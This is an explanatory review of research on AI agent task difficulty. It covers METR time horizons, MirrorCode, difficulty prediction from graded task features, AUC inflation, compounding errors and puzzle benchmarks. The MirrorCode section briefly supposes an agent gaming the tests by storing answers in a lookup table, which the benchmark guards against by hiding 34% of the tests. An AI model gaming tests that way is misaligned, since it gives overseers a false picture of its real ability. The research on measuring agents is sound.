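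To learn more about how feedback affects difficulty, researchers need tasks on which agents can't easily check their work. METR included some in its November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

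The researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. An agent can check whether a program crashes by running it, but it has no similar way to check whether an argument is sound. An evaluation can also seem well designed and turn out months later to have measured the wrong thing.

METR had already assessed verifiable tasks separately when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on these tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task named after a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

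These results fit the idea that agents are weaker where feedback is slow or unclear, but they don't control for human time. If designing a good evaluation takes a person several weeks, agents might fail because the task is long. The best models have a horizon of about one working week, so the curve already predicts that they will fail most tasks that take several weeks. Length is less likely to explain the result for arguments, since a person can presumably read and score one in much less than a week.

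Another source of doubt is that the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, and such estimates were sometimes off by a factor of four on earlier tasks. For a task at an agent's 50% time horizon, a fourfold error changes the predicted success rate from 50% to 23% or 77%. If researchers tend to underestimate the time for open-ended work more than for well-specified work, open-ended tasks will seem harder than their length predicts, even if being open-ended doesn't make them harder for agents.

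The agents may also have scored low because they lacked context. METR's staff know which evaluations the organisation already has, what went wrong with earlier ones and what it needs next. An agent without this knowledge could design a competent evaluation that METR has no use for, and so could an outside professional. Comparing the agents with outside professionals given the same instructions would show how much of the failure is due to poor judgement.

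Agents are improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A design can meet a minimum standard without being useful, so this doesn't contradict the finding that METR's staff had no use for the designs. The improvement is also consistent with the progress that Kwa and colleagues saw on messier tasks, but two verbal ratings can't show whether progress is as fast as on programming. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

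OpenAI has reported a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. But METR's tasks are both easier and more verifiable, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

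### MirrorCode

Some long tasks are at the other extreme, because agents know almost exactly what to produce. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI (Rein, 2026), an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, programming language interpreters and tools for biological data.

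The agent gets the original program, its documentation and some of the tests. Epoch AI points out that these precisely specify what the new program should do, but leave the agent to work out how. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new program has to produce exactly the same output as the original on every one. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, because an agent that could see them all could store the right answers in a table.

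Agents do well even though they must pass every test. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% when the full benchmark came out, although no model could solve the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to finish a task that Epoch AI and METR think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

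With the 12-hour horizon of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and a slope of 0.6, an agent should pass 16% of tasks that take two 40-hour weeks and 3% of tasks that take 17 such weeks. One success by a newer model doesn't disprove these predictions, since an agent with a 3% chance will sometimes succeed. But other long projects show the same pattern. Cotra describes agents writing a web browser or a C compiler and porting a very large game, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

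METR has offered two possible explanations, which could both be true, for why agents do better on MirrorCode than on its earlier tasks. One is that the MirrorCode tasks "provide a precise, checkable specification", and the other is that AI companies are already training models on similar tasks.

The first explanation is plausible because an agent that can compare its output with the original program finds most mistakes soon after making them. It can fix one difference at a time and rerun the comparison after each fix, so an early mistake doesn't have to ruin a project of several weeks. In a research project, a wrong assumption made on the first day may go unnoticed until the end.

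The second explanation predicts the same results. Companies can turn almost any program into a training task of this kind and score the attempts automatically. An agent might do well on MirrorCode because it can check its work during the task, because it practised on thousands of similar tasks beforehand, or for both reasons.

### Why comparing sets of tasks can't settle the cause

Almost every comparison between verifiable and unverifiable work has the same problem. Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are easy to check, but companies have also deliberately targeted them in training, so either could explain the acceleration.

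Tasks that are easy to check but unlike anything in training would help separate the two explanations. WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, comes close. A program can score the results, but the models work without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI found no acceleration on this benchmark, which fits the view that training matters more than ease of checking. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) arrived, too little to rule out an acceleration.

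The amount of computing that agents may use also differs between benchmarks. The Decoder reports that other programming benchmarks often limit each task to between $1 and $10, while one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In Lyptus's security study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon more than tripled when it was allowed five times as many tokens. The advantage on MirrorCode could therefore come partly from larger budgets. To find out how much, researchers would need to run the same agents on both sets of tasks with equal budgets.

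Benchmark designers also choose tasks with current models in mind. Thomas Kwa writes for METR that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Suppose agents pass half of all possible eight-hour tasks, and the designers keep mainly those that agents fail. The success rate on the benchmark will be far below 50%, and the tasks will seem unusually hard for their length. If another benchmark's designers choose eight-hour tasks without regard to agents' results, agents will do better on it, even if the two sets of tasks don't differ in feedback, clarity or novelty.

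The contrast between MirrorCode and METR's judgement tasks shows that human time alone can't predict success across such different kinds of work, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in success is due to feedback. More benchmarks will help only if they separate features that usually occur together, for example with long tasks that have an exact specification but resemble nothing in training. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a task is unlike anything in training, because companies don't publish full lists of what they train on. It is more practical to give the same agent the same task with and without a way to check its work, which holds the agent's training constant.

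## Predicting a task's difficulty before any agent has tried it

Studies of residuals start with human completion time and look for what it leaves unexplained. Other researchers don't use human time. They identify which properties correlate with failure in tasks that agents have already attempted, then use those properties to estimate the difficulty of new tasks from their descriptions. Krsteski and Meyer calculate that running every task in a 100-task benchmark ten times takes about 100 million tokens, while their predictions for the same tasks take about four million.

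### Fitting difficulties, then predicting them

The first of the method's two stages uses item response theory to fit a difficulty to every task that agents have attempted. For *CWE-bench*, every agent attempted each of 250 security tasks four times. The fitted difficulty of 66 tasks is above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent should pass each of them less than half the time. Resampling the results gives from 48 to 78 such tasks. If no agent passes a task, the results show only that it is very hard, and its exact fitted difficulty depends on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

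In the second stage, researchers describe each task by a list of features, x₁ to xₖ, and predict its fitted difficulty from them:

predicted difficulty = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Ridge regression chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (fitted difficulty − predicted difficulty)² + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

The sum of squared errors over all tasks is the same as in ordinary regression. The other term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose there is one feature, measured in standard deviations from its average. With 400 tasks and λ = 100, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary weight by 400 / (400 + 100), so a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40. The penalty matters most when there are more features than tasks, because ordinary regression can then fit the known tasks' results exactly, including the variation due to chance, and predict new tasks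 badly.

Researchers predict a result by putting the predicted difficulty into the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, σ. Suppose the average difficulty is 0 and the weights are 0.4 for domain knowledge and 0.6 for the complexity of the solution. A task one standard deviation above average in domain knowledge and two above average in complexity has a predicted difficulty of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. An agent with ability 1 then has a σ(1 − 1.6) ≈ 35% chance of passing it.

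### Four coding benchmarks

Ge and colleagues tested this method on SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks of the same kind, from a wider range of programs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has command-line tasks. In GSO, the agent must speed up a program until it is at least 95% as fast as an expert's version.

Ge and colleagues described each task in two ways. Language models graded it on 15 features, and another model produced an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. They then hid a fifth of the tasks at a time, fitted the weights to the rest and calculated the AUC on the hidden tasks.

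| Benchmark | Baseline | Embedding | Graded features | Both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The baseline predicts each agent's average success rate, regardless of the task. The ceiling uses item response theory with access to all the results, including the hidden ones. Together, the two kinds of description close 55% of the gap between baseline and ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, and 38% to 45% on the other three benchmarks.

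No method could reach this ceiling on new tasks, because the ceiling is fitted to the same results it predicts, including the part due to chance. Ge and colleagues also hid single results instead of whole tasks, so the item response theory model could still use other agents' results on each task. It scored 0.94 on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.82 on GSO. Predictions from task features scored 0.80 on GSO, so the features were almost as informative there as other agents' results. GSO's scores are also the least stable. The gain over the baseline was 0.07 instead of 0.09 when averaged over 20 random splits of the tasks.

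Ge and colleagues then varied the information given to the grader. At each step they kept the 15 features with the largest weights, so that adding information would not also add features.

| Benchmark | Instructions only | + the program's files | + tests | + correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.834 | 0.848 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.718 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.750 |
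| GSO | 0.726 | 0.727 | 0.725 | 0.797 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.810 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the tests improved difficulty predictions most, because they show what a repair has to achieve, while a bug report describes only what goes wrong. On GSO, almost all of the gain came from the solution, since the name of a slow function gives little idea of how hard it is to speed up. On Terminal-Bench, the instructions already describe the job fully enough that the other information added little.

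A benchmark designer normally has the tests and a solution, so they can expect scores like those in the last column. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a job usually has neither. On SWE-bench Verified, the task instructions alone close about 30% of the gap between baseline and ceiling.

Predicting results on an unseen benchmark is harder still, because few agents appear on more than one leaderboard. Ge and colleagues got round this by splitting an agent's ability into one number for its language model and another for its scaffold:

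P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)

A model's ability can then be estimated on three benchmarks and used to predict its results on the fourth, even with a different scaffold. With the graded features, AUC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, compared with 0.74 and 0.79 when the fit included other tasks from the same benchmark. The baselines fell further, to 0.57 and 0.64, so some of the loss probably comes from poorer estimates of the agents' abilities. Adding the embedding made these predictions worse, although it had helped on familiar benchmarks.

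Predictions of this quality can already save some money. For SWE-bench Pro, Ge and colleagues used them to pick the tasks that would reveal most about an agent's ability. When they could run fewer than 30 tasks, this worked better than picking at random.

### The fifteen graded features

Claude Opus 4.6 graded twelve of the features after reading the instructions, tests and solution. GPT-5.4 graded the other three, which concern the program as a whole, by exploring its files as an agent without attempting the task.

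| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Solution hint | How much of the solution the instructions give away |
| Domain knowledge | How specialised the necessary knowledge is |
| Logical reasoning | How many factors the agent has to reason about |
| Atypicality | How unusual the task is |
| Verification difficulty | How hard it is to check that a solution is right |
| Error specificity | How exactly the instructions describe the fault |
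| Debugging complexity | How hard it is to find the cause |
| Codebase scope | How much of the program the agent has to understand or change |
| Similar issues | Whether this is a common type of problem with known solutions |
| Side-effect risk | How likely the change is to disturb something else |
| Edge cases in tests | How thoroughly the tests cover unusual inputs and errors |
| Solution complexity | How complex the correct change is |
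| Codebase scale | How large the program is |
| Fix localisation | Whether the change is confined to one place |
| Language complexity | How demanding the programming languages are |

Ge and colleagues publish no weights for individual features, so their study can't show whether domain knowledge matters more than ease of checking, or whether either matters much. The grader models assessed 28 features, and Ge and colleagues picked by hand 15 that worked well on all four benchmarks. Domain knowledge and ease of checking are both among the 15, which is the only hint of their importance. The features left out include how clearly the instructions define the expected behaviour and how complicated the program is to set up. Ge and colleagues may have dropped a feature because it was uninformative or because another one already covered it.

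Published weights would still need careful interpretation, because ridge regression spreads weight across correlated features. If two features had identical grades on every task, each would get half the weight, even if only one of them affected agents. Solution complexity, debugging complexity and logical reasoning are likely to be correlated, so all three could have modest weights even if one of them had a large effect.

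How easy a task is to verify also differs from how much feedback the agent gets. One Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens in the science part of a dataset. The test checks for the number 79586 in the answer file, so a grader who knows the right answer could call the task easy to verify. But the agent can't see the test, and nothing warns it that its count is wrong if it leaves out part of the data.

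The grades also depend on which model assigns them. When GPT-5.4 graded the twelve features instead of Claude Opus 4.6, the AUC from combining the grades with the embedding fell from 0.80 to 0.70 on GSO, slightly below the baseline, but rose from 0.81 to 0.83 on Terminal-Bench. Both models used the same feature definitions, so a grade of 4 for domain knowledge partly depends on which model gave it.

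### Seventeen benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer extended the approach beyond programming. They collected results from 497 agents, which combine 216 models with 90 scaffolds, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The tasks include METR's three task collections, as well as mathematics contests, web navigation, office work and security.

They rescaled the fitted difficulties within each benchmark so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. A predictor's score is the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty. Because of the rescaling, the score depends on how well the predictor orders tasks within a benchmark, and predicting that office tasks are harder than simple function calls, for example, doesn't improve it.

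Their predictors see a description of the task, the environment and the available actions, but no solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes out its reasoning about the task. Then a small open model, Qwen3-8B, reads this reasoning, and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. Krsteski and Meyer measure the model's uncertainty at that point as entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. High entropy means the reasoning is hard for the small model to predict, which might be a sign of a difficult task.

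| Information | Familiar benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embedding | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The full set adds entropy from four more models, the disagreement among all five, the structure of the description and information about the benchmark. In a comparison of statistical methods, ridge regression picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones. Guessing would give 50%. Results on unseen benchmarks varied so much that on some the predicted order was probably no better than chance.

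More flexible methods didn't solve this problem. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did slightly better than ridge regression on familiar benchmarks (0.48 against 0.45) but much worse on unseen ones (0.13 against 0.28). It had evidently learned patterns that hold only within particular benchmarks.

These results look much weaker than those of Ge and colleagues, partly because the two studies gave their predictors different information. Adding tests and solutions raised the AUC on SWE-bench Verified by 0.05, and Krsteski and Meyer used no solutions. Their tasks are also more varied. The rest of the apparent difference comes from the choice of score.

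### Why AUC flatters

AUC compares a successful attempt with a failed one, and these usually involve different agents as well as different tasks. For a success by agent a on task t and a failure by agent b on task u, the predictor is right if

ability of a − predicted difficulty of t > ability of b − predicted difficulty of u

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, only the agents' abilities affect the predicted chance of success. AUC is then the chance that the agent in a randomly chosen success is stronger than the agent in a randomly chosen failure, which is well above 50% because strong agents succeed more often.

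In the earlier example with two agents and two tasks, the correct difficulties gave an AUC of 0.75. If both tasks had the same predicted difficulty, the strong agent's two successes would have higher predictions than the weak agent's two failures. The AUC would be a perfect 1, even though the predictions would use no information about the tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer measured the effect on their own data.

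| Predicted difficulty | AUC |
|---|---|
| The fitted difficulty itself | 0.937 |
| The average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same for every task | 0.715 |
| Fitted difficulties, randomly shuffled | 0.610 |

Predicting the benchmark average for each task gives an AUC of 0.806, even though every task in a benchmark gets the same prediction. A predictor can therefore reach an AUC of 0.8 and still be useless to a designer choosing among draft tasks for one benchmark.

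This criticism doesn't undermine the results of Ge and colleagues, because they report a baseline. The baseline predicts each agent's average success rate on every task, which treats all tasks as equally difficult, and it scores 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified. Adding task features raises the score by 0.12, to 0.84, and that gain reflects real information about the tasks. A reader who compares the 0.84 only with the 0.5 of random guessing will overestimate that information almost threefold.

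Rank correlation penalises a predictor for chance errors in the fitted difficulties. A few lucky runs can put two tasks of nearly equal difficulty in the wrong order, and a predictor that orders them correctly then scores lower. The true link between features and difficulty is therefore somewhat stronger than 0.40.

### Broken and memorised tasks

After agents have attempted a task, the gap between its fitted and predicted difficulty can point to something the description doesn't reveal. Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with two bug reports from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had discussed in an audit. In that audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of them.

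Both bug reports had a predicted difficulty of 0.05 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. One left out information that agents needed. Its fitted difficulty was 1.46, a residual of +1.41, and agents passed it only 9% of the time. The other was an example of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the problem or its solution in training. Its fitted difficulty was −0.51, a residual of −0.56, and agents passed it 72% of the time.

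Both residuals have the expected sign, but the evidence that residuals can detect faulty tasks is weak. A rank correlation of about 0.4 leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained. If residuals follow a bell curve, about 6% of sound tasks would have one of +1.41 or more, and about 27% would have one of −0.56 or less, so the contaminated task would not stand out. The predictions also added nothing in these two cases because they were identical, so sorting the tasks by success rate would have given the same order.

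Residuals will be more useful when predictions improve. For now, they could help an auditor decide which tasks to read first, such as those that look routine but that strong agents always fail. The auditor still has to read the tasks, because a large positive residual may also mean that a task is hard in a way the features miss.

### Separate scales for knowledge and reasoning

Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales are the fullest attempt to score a task's knowledge and reasoning demands separately, instead of combining them in one fitted difficulty. Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover everyday, formal, natural, applied and social knowledge. The other two are atypicality and volume, and a separate control variable measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

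A question can score high on one scale and zero on another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question may be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues relate the levels to how many people can answer a question, not to how long people take. A long, tedious calculation could therefore take hours and still have a low level. By their rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They have not yet calibrated the levels by testing large samples of people.

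GPT-4o graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its grades agreed well with those of five human graders on a sample of 900. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. To estimate logical reasoning at level 3, for example, they used only questions with no other demand above 3, so that a lack of specialist knowledge was less likely to be mistaken for bad reasoning.

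Rating each kind of demand on a separate scale can reveal differences between benchmarks that a model's overall scores do not. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model correctly answered 61.8% of the questions in OlymMATH Easy, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and 59.1% of those in the science benchmark GPQA, although GPQA demands less reasoning and much more knowledge of natural and applied science. The model scored only 13.3% on the harder OlymMATH set, which demands more reasoning but is about the same on the other scales.

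Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason before answering were better at logic and mathematics. A larger model should therefore gain more on GPQA, and a model with better training in reasoning should gain more on OlymMATH. This conflicts with the Rasch model's assumption that any two models differ by the same amount on every task.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model to predict its results from the graded demands. The average AUC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Because each AUC covers only one model, differences in ability between models can't inflate it, and giving every question the same difficulty would score 0.5. Differences between benchmarks can still inflate the AUC. GPT-4o correctly answered 27% of the questions in one benchmark and 99% in another, so distinguishing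 between kinds of question can raise the AUC a lot.

Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success directly from the task's text. It matched the demand scales on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and further on new benchmarks. Graded features carried over to new material better than methods that use the raw text, as they did in the study by Ge and colleagues.

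All the test items are questions with a definite answer, and none requires an agent to act. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that call for long answers or have several valid solutions, and they expect that tasks for agents will need better automatic grading. No scale measures whether an agent can test its work, how it recovers from a mistake, or whether the instructions are complete. *Scales++* (2025) uses the 16 capability and knowledge scales to choose small sets of test questions for language models. To find out how much of agents' failure the scales explain, researchers would have to rate agent tasks on them and compare the predictions with agents' results.

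### Causes and predictions

Zhou and colleagues say that comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives a causal explanation of the model's failures. For example, they calculate that the DeepSeek model would do only a little worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, if its quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, but much worse if it fell to 1. This is plausible, since typical GSM8K questions have a quantitative demand of 2. But the calculation comes from curves fitted to existing questions, and nobody changed a question's quantitative demand while keeping everything else the same.

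Ge and colleagues are more cautious about causes, but they suspect that some properties of the tests make tasks harder, because the grader had to assess properties that the instructions don't describe. That doesn't follow, since developers may write more thorough tests for complicated bugs, and agents may fail because the bugs are complicated. In that case, removing half the tests would hardly change the success rate, whereas it would raise the rate if agents fail because thorough tests catch mistakes that less thorough tests miss.

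The grades may also reflect a general impression of difficulty instead of the separate features, because Claude Opus 4.6 was told that the purpose was to predict the task's difficulty. A task that seemed hard overall might get high grades for domain knowledge, debugging and reasoning alike. Such grades would predict failure well even if domain knowledge had no effect on agents. To check this, researchers could use a separate grader for each feature and not mention difficulty.

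Predicting difficulty on unseen benchmarks is better evidence that a feature causes difficulty than predicting it on familiar ones, because accidental patterns often disappear when the source of the tasks changes. But it doesn't prove causation. Description length correlated with difficulty as strongly on unseen benchmarks as on familiar ones, yet adding a paragraph that explains a task would probably make the task easier.

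None of these predictors includes human completion time, so many of the graded features may partly measure how long a task is. Tasks with a complex solution, a large program or a hidden cause all take people longer. This could explain why graded features predict difficulty well here, while almost none of the 25 factors tested on METR's tasks did so once human time was taken into account. When Krsteski and Meyer used fitted difficulty to predict human time on 1,676 tasks, the rank correlation was only 0.42, so difficulty seems to depend on much besides human time, though errors in both measures also weaken the correlation. Adding human time to the ridge regression as a sixteenth feature would show how much the grades improve the prediction beyond what human time provides. SWE-bench Verified already has annotators' time estimates, though these are rough, especially for short repairs.

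## The number of steps, in theory and in experiments

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would then finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Compounding errors would make success rates fall as human completion time rises, even if the steps of a long task were no harder than those of a short one.

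Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to get the number of steps that an agent can complete with success rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the number of steps it can complete. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step would gain less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it could complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make steady progress look like a slowdown.

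### A half-life for agents

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord therefore counts minutes of human time instead. Suppose an agent has the same small risk of failure, λ, for every minute that a person would need. If a task of t minutes has n equal parts, each part succeeds with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, and the whole task with a probability of (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the parts get smaller, this approaches e^(−λt), so it doesn't matter how anyone divides the task. Success halves each time the task gets longer by h = ln 2 / λ:

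P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord calls h the agent's half-life because radioactive atoms decay by the same rule. This half-life equals the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon.

METR measured a larger gap, of four to six times. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

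| Human time | Constant risk per minute | METR's curve (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

Ord found that a constant-risk model fits METR's data about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. But if METR's measured gap is right, agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the constant-risk model predicts.

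Variation between tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are risky for an agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the other half are safer, with a half-life of four hours. Averaged over both kinds, the 50% horizon is 45 minutes and the 80% horizon is 10 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The risky tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths. At long lengths, nearly all the successes come from the safer tasks, so the agent still passes 30% of three-hour tasks, compared with 6% if every task had a half-life of 45 minutes.

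Recovery from errors could also produce the gap, but only if it works better on long tasks. An agent that immediately repairs nine in ten of its errors has a tenth of the risk per minute, so all its horizons become ten times as long and the ratio between them stays the same. But if an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and always repairs it ten steps later, only errors from the last ten steps remain at the end, so the agent fails about 10% of tasks whether they have 10 steps or 1,000.

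The risk could also change as the agent works. It would fall, for example, if agents made most of their serious mistakes while interpreting the instructions. Gus Hamilton tested for a changing risk by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines fail:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk of failure per minute is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly about 0.6, a value that makes the 50% horizon 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. Ord now accepts that the risk probably isn't constant. For METR's human baseliners, k was about 0.4. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and still on more than 20% at 12 hours, where the rate would be 0.4% if the risk were constant.

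METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but neither fit is evidence of what causes the risk to fall. If some tasks are riskier than others, agents fail the risky ones early, so the tasks on which they are still succeeding after an hour are mostly safe. The average risk then falls even if the risk within each task stays constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a mix of tasks with different but constant risks can reproduce METR's curve exactly at its usual slopes. Repeated attempts at the same task also usually all pass or all fail. Variation between tasks therefore probably explains much of the fall in risk.

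### Adding steps and nothing else

Curves fitted to METR's tasks can't show whether extra steps cause failure, because longer tasks also differ in other ways. Sinha and colleagues built a task in which they could change only the number of steps. They gave language models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model doesn't need to plan, because the words it receives determine what it does next, and it needs no outside knowledge beyond arithmetic.

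All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that Sinha and colleagues first tested without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Its accuracy per turn must therefore have fallen, and the measurements confirmed this. An earlier mistake doesn't by itself lower accuracy per turn, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

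Accuracy might have fallen because the text the model had to read grew longer, or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many of them were wrong. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat, though very large models were almost unaffected. The more wrong answers the history contained, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

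Models that reason before they answer didn't show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because they don't see their earlier reasoning. For models without reasoning, deleting older turns from the context reduced the effect.

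Reasoning also increased the number of steps that a model could do in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without reasoning. Among the models that used it, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at a success rate of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step was constant, GPT-5 made one error in about 10,000 steps, Claude one in 1,900 and Gemini one in 540.

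These results show that extra steps alone can cause failure, but they don't provide a rate that applies to other tasks. Even on this task, the same number of additions was easier or harder depending on how Sinha and colleagues divided them into turns. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with turns of middling length. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it, for example because the agent repeated an earlier mistake. They caution that judging single steps on such tasks is subjective.

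A risk of failure that rises during a run is compatible with the falling risk in METR's data, because Sinha and colleagues followed models through one kind of task, while METR's curve compares different tasks. At long lengths, most of the successes in METR's data come from tasks where failure is less likely.

### Long puzzles and short ones

The number of steps can predict success well within one kind of task but badly between kinds. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own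 is there too.

Accuracy on each puzzle fell as the solution got longer, eventually to almost zero, but accuracy did not follow solution length across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and its solutions were valid only up to about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few worked examples of them.

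Even within Tower of Hanoi, the error rate was not constant. Claude made its first error after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. Giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped. This fits Sinha and colleagues' view that the models failed at carrying out the solution rather than at finding it.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that Shojaee and colleagues had mistaken practical limits for inability. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, yet models were marked as failing these puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped listing moves and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few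 trials.

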